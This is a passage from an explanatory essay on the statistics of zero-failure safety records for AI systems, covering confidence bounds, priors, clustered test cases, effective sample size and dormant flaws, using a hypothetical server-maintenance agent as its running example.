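# How much a long record of safe AI behaviour proves when failures share hidden causes

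## What a failure-free record shows when trials are independent

A safety record shows how often a system has failed over a period of testing or use. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such records when deciding whether to release a model. They put it through thousands of test questions, have their own staff and a few customers use it, and count how often it does something dangerous. Often the count is zero. Surgeons, drug regulators and aircraft engineers dealt with the same kind of evidence long before, and the statistics of a zero count are old and well understood. The standard calculation treats every observation as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable for unrelated patients in different hospitals but less so for ten thousand runs of one computer program, where a single hidden flaw can determine many outcomes. It is still the place to start, because shared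 causes generally make a clean record weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

Suppose a company has let an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, do 10,000 maintenance jobs on the company's servers. The company fears that the agent will delete data it has no permission to delete, but nobody has seen this happen in any of those jobs. What can the company infer about the next job, or the next million?

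A *trial* is one unit of observed behaviour that can pass or fail, such as a test prompt or a run. Here, each trial is one episode. A *failure* is an outcome of the kind being studied, so an agent that does a job badly but deletes nothing has not failed. A *clean record* is a series of trials in which nobody observed a failure. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial ends in failure. Trials are *independent* if, once you know the failure rate, learning the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of another.

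### The upper bound on the failure rate

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the probability that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. If the agent deletes data in one episode out of 1,000 on average, the chance of 10,000 clean episodes is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, so the company can rule out that rate. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce a clean record 37 percent of the time, so the company cannot rule it out.

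Somewhere between the two lies a rate at which a clean record becomes too improbable to credit. By convention statisticians draw the line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95 percent upper confidence bound. For large n there is a short cut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p when p is small, so the bound comes to about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". With 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful test requests called AdvBench, the bound is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174. With 10,000 it is 0.03 percent, or one in about 3,300. A company that plans a million episodes a month should notice that the bound leaves room for some 300 deletions a month.

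A 1983 medical journal article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule famous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit the article's main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the report doesn't establish that the new agent is as safe as the old one, let alone safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

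The 95 percent means that any true rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. People can easily misread it as a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies below the bound. To give a probability for the rate itself, an assessor has to say what she believed about it before seeing the record.

The bound also assumes that observers would have noticed a failure, but a clean record means only that nobody saw one. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a zero count to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed and for how long. The bound is easy to correct if one can estimate the share of failures detected. If the company's logs catch only half of all wrongful deletions, the real failure rate is twice the visible one, and the bound on the real rate doubles to 0.06 percent.

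### How far a clean record moves belief

An assessor's *prior* is the probability she gives a hypothesis before taking the record into account, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

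Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-team benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts written to provoke a model into harmful answers. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model, a worse one with harm rate p and a better one with half that rate, since a reduction of 50 percent is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean result the likelihood ratio is

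[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A run of 520 refusals in a row is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.001 as it is if the rate is 0.0005. An assessor who began by considering the two rates equally likely would therefore lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent.

By the same formula, the agent's 10,000 clean episodes cut the odds of a failure rate of one in 1,000, against one in 2,000, by a factor of about 150, which is nearly enough to decide between them. If the rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.61, so an assessor who gave each a 50 percent chance would lower the higher rate's chance to 38 percent. If they are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the ratio is 0.95, and she would lower it only to 49 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence about failure rates well above 1/n, here one in 10,000, and almost none about rates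 well below it.

Kaur's figures show how steeply the cost rises. The columns on odds compare the rate in the left-hand column with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Chance that 10,000 trials are all clean | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
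| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

When the harm rate is ten times lower, halving the odds takes about ten times as many trials. At a rate of one in 100, it takes 138 prompts, which can be run in an afternoon. At one in 10,000, it takes 13,862, which is more than the agent's whole record.

Because testers can run only a limited number of trials, Kaur calculates the harm rate below which even their largest clean test is weak evidence of safety. If N is the largest number of independent trials a tester can run, a clean result can halve the odds that a model is unsafe only when the harm rate exceeds about 1.39/N. For the limit Kaur assumes, 100,000 prompts, that rate is 1.4 in 100,000. A rich laboratory with automated tests could run more, but ten times the prompts would lower the threshold only tenfold. Halving the odds is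 also a weak standard. Kaur derives the standard from the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, should insist on cutting the odds by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, that takes 92,097 clean prompts, nearly all of the assumed 100,000.

A clean record is stronger evidence against a given failure rate when the alternative is no failures at all than when it is half that rate. But this reduces the number of trials needed by only a factor of about two, and the shortfall is several factors of ten. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic misuse lies below the boundary, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured. If a harm is that rare, though, a larger benchmark will not certify its absence, and the assurance has to come from another kind of evidence.

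Kaur aims partly to defend benchmarks against critics who call them worthless, and for common harms the defence succeeds. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of one in 100, Kaur finds that a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. That is correct, but at this rate the worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers, so a single one also favours the better hypothesis. For dangerous failures, the comparison that matters is at lower rates. At one in 1,000, a clean record multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 0.77, while one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.54. At one in 100,000, a clean record barely changes the odds, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them.

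The formula depends on both the number of trials and how often the testing procedure brings out the failure in an unsafe model compared with an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a skilled attack campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. If such a campaign fails, that one result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence either way, however high its success rate.

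### The part that prior belief plays

An assessor who uses likelihood ratios must still choose a prior, and with a clean record that choice matters more than people tend to expect. The uniform prior, an obvious candidate, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It gives an upper bound of 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. But statisticians also regard other priors as neutral, and Winkler and colleagues found that these give very different results when there are no failures. For the 167 patients, a family of such priors gives 95 percent upper bounds ranging from 1.8 percent to arbitrarily close to zero. With many failures in the data, the differences would become negligible.

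Their remedy is to put real knowledge into the prior. They suppose an assessor who expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and who is 95 percent sure that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, her upper bound is 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Her bound is better only if she had good reason for her expectation. A company deploying an AI agent might have such reason if it has long experience of similar systems, but might not if the system is new.

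An upper bound is also conservative in only one direction. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know the probability that she had the disorder. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives 1.8 percent, while using the average rate from a carefully chosen prior gives 5.3 percent, so the bound made the illness look less likely. Anyone who uses a bound in a further calculation, such as a bound on the false-alarm rate of a program that monitors an AI agent, can make the same mistake.

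### From past episodes to future ones

A company about to expand its use of an agent cares less about the failure rate as such than about whether the next stretch of operation will go well. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini answered that question for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the program survives a further time t with probability e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so they average this probability over all possible values of λ, giving each value its posterior weight. Starting from a flat prior, on which no rate is more likely than any other, the average is

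t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an assessor knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for another t₀ without failure is one half. After a year without failure, for example, there is an even chance of a failure within the next year. The assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failure.

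For separate trials, the equivalent formula under a uniform prior gives the probability that the next m trials will all be clean, after n clean trials, as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean episodes, the agent has a 10,001/10,002 chance of passing the next one, about a one-half chance of passing all of the next 10,000, and about a 1 percent chance of passing all of the next million. A record that justifies trusting the agent for one more episode is therefore compatible with near-certainty of at least one failure in large-scale use, and AI systems tend to move quickly from small trials to very large use.

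Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic. Engineers do not begin in total ignorance, and it is strange to give serious weight to the possibility that a finished product fails every few minutes. Littlewood and Strigini therefore calculated what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude afterwards that the program meets its requirement. In their worked example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the program has run for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) without failure. The assessor must already have given a 45.8 percent probability to surviving the million hours, which the test raises to 50 percent. With other suitable priors, the starting figure is even closer to 50 percent.

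A modest clean record can leave someone highly confident in a system, but that confidence comes almost wholly from the prior, so anyone who defends track records has to justify the prior separately. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual justifications, including good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They judged that each helped somewhat, but that even together they fell well short of the most extreme requirements.

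### Tests too long to run

Those requirements come from civil aviation authorities, who ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation from certain equipment. This limit is less extravagant than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating at that rate for 30 years would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

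In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With ten copies it would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer.

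AI developers can make copies far more cheaply than that, and they can often test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli admit that speed helps in some cases. A system that receives one input a day, and that a tester can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need about 16 months of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the mechanism that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. How much testing can prove depends on the system and on what its owners can afford.

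The best-known calculation of this sort outside aviation is for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three, with a mile as the trial, gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have to go twelve and a half years without a death. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

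Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost covered the shorter distance. It had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died in a crash along the way, and Waymo's published case for safety rests mostly on more common events. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with minor injury. An earlier analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles, and its outcomes were chosen partly because the mileage was enough to test them statistically. That is sensible, but a low rate of minor crashes is evidence about the rate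 of deaths only if the two have similar causes.

### Where independence fails

The bound, the likelihood ratios and the mileage all come from multiplying 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only when the trials are independent. At the opposite extreme, a single condition, perhaps a setting on the company's servers, decided the outcome of all 10,000 episodes, and if it had been different, every episode would have ended in a deletion. The record then amounts to one trial. With n = 1, the 95 percent upper bound is 95 percent, so the company has learned almost nothing. Real records lie between these extremes, and the number of trials alone isn't enough to determine where.

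Test cases often share a source. Kaur points out that benchmark authors write a modest number of templates and then produce many paraphrases of each, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A hundred such prompts therefore provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. A human attacker's attempts are also related if the attacker tries a hundred approaches and adapts each to the response to the last. Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial, and says that evaluators are most likely to overstate their results by counting it as a hundred.

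Copies of a model share one set of weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves. Unlike the 167 patients in the radiology report, who all had different bodies, ten thousand copies of the agent are the same system. Adding copies therefore multiplies the hours of observation but doesn't add any independently built systems. The arithmetic still holds if each copy meets situations drawn at random from the same mix that later copies will meet, because the record then samples the situations, and p describes how one fixed model performs across them. But a flaw that stayed dormant through the whole record is present in every copy, and a change that affects them all, such as a software update or a new kind of request, can trigger it in all of them on the same day.

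Episodes share conditions as well. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and they mention that the same operating system may be far more dependable at one site than at another. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so even hundreds of millions of miles are little evidence of how they would drive on a country lane. For language models, Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to about 9,000 real questions from users. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers write.

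A clean record on one mix of situations sets no upper bound on the failure rate in another, unless there is some reason to think the two mixes are alike in the ways that affect failure. Failures may occur only in situations that the tests hardly ever included but that come up every day in real use. If all 10,000 of the agent's episodes took place on servers with standard names and recent backups, and the next customer's servers have neither, the bound of one in 3,300 does not apply to episodes on that customer's servers.

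## Clustered test cases and effective sample size

When a tester fills in one template, such as a request to clear out a customer's old files, with different names, folders and deadlines, the resulting prompts form a *cluster*, a group of trials with a common source. Survey statisticians have had a standard correction for clusters since the 1960s, because interviewing ten households on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten households in ten towns, but neighbours tend to be alike.

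### Why similar trials count for less

Take one cluster of m trials and score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. Each score has the same variance, σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Any two scores in the cluster then have a covariance of ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the m variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² turns the sum into an average:

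variance of the average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent trials would give σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and it stays the same when a test has K separate clusters of equal size. Dividing the total number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would estimate the average as precisely:

effective sample size = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = K / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

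In the second form, adding variants shrinks (1 − ρ)/m towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged, so the effective sample size can never exceed K/ρ. With 20 templates and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 200. Fifty variants of each template give an effective size of 169, and five hundred give 196.

Medical researchers face this limit when they have to randomise whole clinics or villages. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a trial of lay workers who encourage new mothers to breastfeed. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm of the trial. A trial that randomised individual women would have needed 385 per arm to detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent. To match its power, a trial that randomises teams needs more than 385ρ teams per arm, and similar trials had found values of ρ from 0.005 to 0.07. If ρ is 0.005, two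 teams per arm are enough in principle, and with 20 the trial needs only 22 women from each. If ρ is 0.07, the trial needs 27 teams per arm, so 20 are too few no matter how many women it recruits from each.

The number of judgments needed rises steeply as the effective sample size nears its ceiling. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates that matching n₀ independent judgments takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) judgments from a single cluster. If ρ is 0.01, matching 50 independent judgments takes 99 from the cluster, matching 90 takes 891, and matching 99 takes 9,801, but no number is enough to match 100.

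Even a small ρ can greatly increase the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) when clusters are large. By the arithmetic in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard error by 4 percent with ten observations per cluster, but more than triples it with a thousand. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. It treats the subjects as clusters and measures the gap between models adjacent in the ranking. The median ρ is only 0.001, yet the median design effect is 1.88. The design effect for the models ranked fourth and fifth is 31.5, because a few subjects account for most of the gap between them.

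At the other extreme, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules that engineers had written. A model tends to get the questions from one rule all right or all wrong, with a ρ of about 0.9, so the effective size can be at most 118/0.9, or 131, and they put it at about 130. This makes the margin of error on a model's score about seven times as wide as it would be with 6,690 independent questions, so the three best models, which score within a point of each other, can't be ranked.

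### Clustered standard errors

To correct AI evaluations for clustering, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a tool that social scientists already used. The *clustered standard error* starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for related questions:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ].

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary error. The method doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ, because it calculates the correlation from the scores, and it works with clusters of different sizes.

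Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tried the formula on three benchmarks with the company's models. DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives DROP an effective sample size of about 1,030 independent questions. MGSM puts 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, and its ratio was 1.88. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and its ratio was 1.10. Its effective sample size is nearly three times DROP's, although it has only about a third as many questions. Miller concluded that Llama 3's developers had probably published confidence intervals for their reading tests that were too narrow.

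To use the formula, an evaluator has to know what the clusters are. The advice in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, is to cluster on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the test's authors picked separately. For a reading test that is the passage. A prompt is itself a cluster if the tester runs it several times, and Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions. (Repeated grading has the same weakness: *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) puts ten ratings of one item by one AI judge at 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.)

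Kaur found a safety disclosure that leaves the unit of measurement unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four prompts in 328 gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that can draw out a bad response. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. One of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, which is an example of intracluster correlation.

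### Templates and repositories

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and it comes out too small when there are few clusters. This adds to a problem that small tests have even without clustering. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas give error bars that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

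Estimates of how much this matters in practice rested largely on theory until November 2026, when Qiu (2026) checked the predictions against real evaluation results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt each problem 64 times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty fixed and varying only the number of templates the problems came from.

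| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score | The same, after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so an evaluator who used ten templates could not have told from its width that it missed the truth about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a close relative of Miller's method, helped a good deal. With ten templates it still missed 15 percent of the time, because a small set of templates contains little information about how much templates differ.

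To remedy this, Qiu takes that information from a pilot on 15 other questions, which gave a ρ of 0.74. By the design-effect formula, 100 problems from ten templates are then equivalent to 13 independent ones, and the ordinary interval should be 2.77 times as wide. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage on the concentrated designs back to 93–98 percent.

The textbook formula was less accurate at predicting how much the spread would grow between the first row and the last. It gave a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. Qiu traced the gap to the baseline, which drew a large share of the available templates (40 of 85 at one difficulty level) and so varied less than the formula assumes. A version that accounts for the finite pool of templates predicted 3.49, the median over 20 ways of splitting the questions. Single predictions were off by as much as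 16 percent.

In the second test, SWE-bench Verified, ρ was much lower, at about 0.04. The test consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source software projects, or repositories, and Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for forty tasks picked at random, so they were worth about 26 random ones. The difference from GSM-Symbolic makes sense, because two faults in one software project may have little to do with each other, while two variants of a template are the same problem with different numbers. Much of the small correlation came from some repositories having harder tasks, and ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu allowed for difficulty.

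Even with a ρ this low, intervals can be unreliable when the tasks come from too few repositories. When all forty tasks came from a single repository, the ordinary interval contained the true score 83 percent of the time. The interval from resampling repositories never did, because there was only one repository to resample. The value of ρ also varied between systems, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. It depends on both the model and the benchmark, so an evaluator can't estimate it once for a benchmark and use it for every later model.

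A third data set, MATH-500, showed that the formula can fit for reasons other than a shared hidden source. MATH-500 has no templates or other labelled sources, so Qiu grouped its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and treated these as clusters. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of the combinations, the formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.14. The measured factor was 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 58 to 95 percent. But the scores had varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed, the ordinary interval covered the truth 99 percent of the time without any correction. The formula will fit whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. To attribute the correlation to a shared source, an evaluator has to fix the mix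 of subject and difficulty first and then check whether any correlation remains.

Test cases can also share a source that their labels don't show. GSM-Symbolic's easy and hard templates come from the same 100 original questions, and Qiu's first analysis split the templates at random within each level, which put versions of the same question in both the pilot and the evaluation. This made no difference to the average score, but it made the correction look better than it was for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. On a split without this overlap, the widened intervals for that measure contained the true value only 76 percent of the time with ten templates. This is a worry for safety testing, where people often want to know whether a model will ever do something in many attempts.

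### Finding clusters in the text of the prompts

Many safety benchmarks don't label which prompts share a source. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026) inferred the clusters from the prompts' wording. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They first checked whether the embeddings bunched together more than scattered points would, and found that they did in all 15 benchmarks and subsets examined, though only weakly in some.

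The method then groups the closest prompts, treats all prompts in a group as having the same success rate, and averages the rates of the groups. It tries many numbers of groups and gives more weight to those that fit the observed outcomes. The team ran four sets of attack prompts against two small open models, 25 times each, and found that the usual approach overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method's errors in predicting results on prompts not used to fit it were also 4 to 73 percent smaller than those of the usual approach.

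The method's intervals can be too narrow for anyone who wants to generalise to new prompts, because they leave out the uncertainty about groups of prompts that are not in the test set. In one of the attack sets, the correction narrowed the interval for one model's success rate from 22–40 percent to 24–28 percent, even though fewer independent prompts should mean a wider interval. This happened because the method averages over the groups that are present, and 25 runs of each prompt estimate those precisely. Similar wording is also only a stand-in for a shared cause of failure. Two prompts that look nothing alike may trigger the same flaw, and the embeddings would put them in different groups.

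### No failures, no estimate

A method that reads the prompts can propose clusters before any failure occurs. The other methods estimate clustering from which failures occur together, and a clean record has no failures. In Miller's formula, every score in a clean record equals the average, so every product of deviations from the average is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Resampling templates from a clean record produces another clean record. Llewellyn and colleagues' method would favour a small number of groups, because a single shared success rate fits identical outcomes best, but it would do so whether or not failures tend to cluster.

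This problem also arises in health surveys. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for users of a large American survey, defines the design effect of a proportion as its variance accounting for clustering, divided by p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed proportion. With no cases, both quantities are zero, so the design effect is undefined. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell analysts to use the actual sample size when this happens, and to have an official review the figure before the agency publishes it. For an AI record with no failures, the same rule would reintroduce the assumption of independence when nobody can test it. A single failure would hardly help, since it takes at least two to show whether failures tend to occur in the same cluster.

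So an evaluator has to estimate ρ another way, either from earlier models' results on the same prompts, as Qiu did with SWE-bench, or from how milder mistakes cluster in the record at hand. Either way, she assumes that the failure she fears would cluster like the failures she has seen, but there is some reason to think that rare failures cluster more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ran three models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics templates. The errors were concentrated on particular values. In one template, 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred with the fraction 2/7. In another, 86 percent of the errors by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math occurred when the recipe called for one cup of water, because the model then tried to convert cups into teaspoons. When Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over more answers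 to each problem, which removes random slips, the remaining errors were even more concentrated.

### A worked example with 20 templates

Suppose the maintenance agent's 10,000 clean episodes were test runs from 20 templates with 500 prompts each. Suppose also that ρ is 0.1 and the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000. How likely was the clean record?

If the trials were independent, each template would come through its 500 prompts clean 61 percent of the time, and all 20 would do so 0.005 percent of the time. To allow for clustering, one can use the *beta-binomial model*, which gives each template its own failure rate and draws these rates from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters fix the curve:

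α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.009 and β is 8.991. The probability that all m prompts from one template pass is

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next prompt passes given that all the previous ones did. The first prompt from a template has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. After 499 passes, the last has about a one in 56,000 chance, because a template that has passed so often is very likely one of the harmless ones. Multiplying the 500 factors gives a 96.4 percent chance that every prompt from one template passes, and raising 0.964 to the power of 20 gives a 48 percent chance for all 20 templates. An agent that deletes data once in a thousand episodes would on average do so ten times in a test of this size, but it has an almost even chance of finishing the test with no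 deletions.

Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials overstates the chance of seeing no failures here. The design effect is 50.9 and the effective size is 196, so the formula gives 0.999^196, or 82 percent, while the beta-binomial model gives 48 percent. They differ because the effective sample size matches only the variance of an average, and two distributions with the same variance can have very different chances of a zero. Kaur therefore treats the substitution as a rough approximation and recommends the beta-binomial model for the bound that evaluators report.

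The same calculation for other values of ρ shows how much the result depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from the record. The rows for 0.04 and 0.74 use Qiu's values for repositories and templates, which come from right and wrong answers rather than dangerous acts.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean record at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | The same, by the short cut | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
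|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 3% | 19% | 0.08% |
| 0.04 | 477 | 23% | 62% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 196 | 48% | 82% | 0.41% |
| 0.74 | 27 | 94% | 97% | 4.6% |

The last column replaces the rule of three. At a ρ of 0.1, the company's upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 3,300 to one in about 250. The likelihood ratio between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 also weakens. The clean record now cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.4 instead of about 150, so an assessor who started at 50 percent for that rate would still be at 41 percent.

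More variants would lower the bound, but only slowly. They can lower it because the ceiling of K/ρ applies to averages, not to zero counts. Using ten times as many prompts from the same 20 templates lowers the bound from 0.41 to 0.26 percent. Keeping to 10,000 prompts but spreading them over 200 templates lowers it to 0.09 percent.

These figures also depend on the beta distribution, which is convenient but may be wrong. Suppose instead that about one template in 100 is bad and fails on a tenth of its prompts, while the rest never fail. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000 and ρ is still 0.1, but the record is now clean whenever none of the 20 templates is bad. That happens 82 percent of the time, the same figure the short cut gave. The errors in Kim and colleagues' study look more like this second case, with the numbers in a problem taking the place of templates. If dangerous failures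 are like that too, fifty variants would expose a bad template 99.5 percent of the time, and the other 450 would add almost nothing. The bound would then depend almost entirely on how many different templates the testers thought of.

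## Flaws that the record never triggered

The corrections for clustering treat the 20 templates as a fair sample of the jobs the agent will meet later. They don't help if a flaw can appear only in a kind of job that no template covers. A *latent flaw* is a defect that exists in a system but has not yet become apparent, and its *trigger condition* is the circumstance in which it produces failures. A *dormant flaw* is a latent flaw whose trigger condition did not occur in the record.

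Suppose the maintenance agent cannot recognise a mirrored folder, which a server keeps synchronised with a copy at another site. It mistakes the folder or its copy for a forgotten duplicate and deletes it. The company's own servers have no mirrored folders, so the agent completes 10,000 jobs without a wrongful deletion and would still have made none after ten million.

### Three hypotheses about the agent

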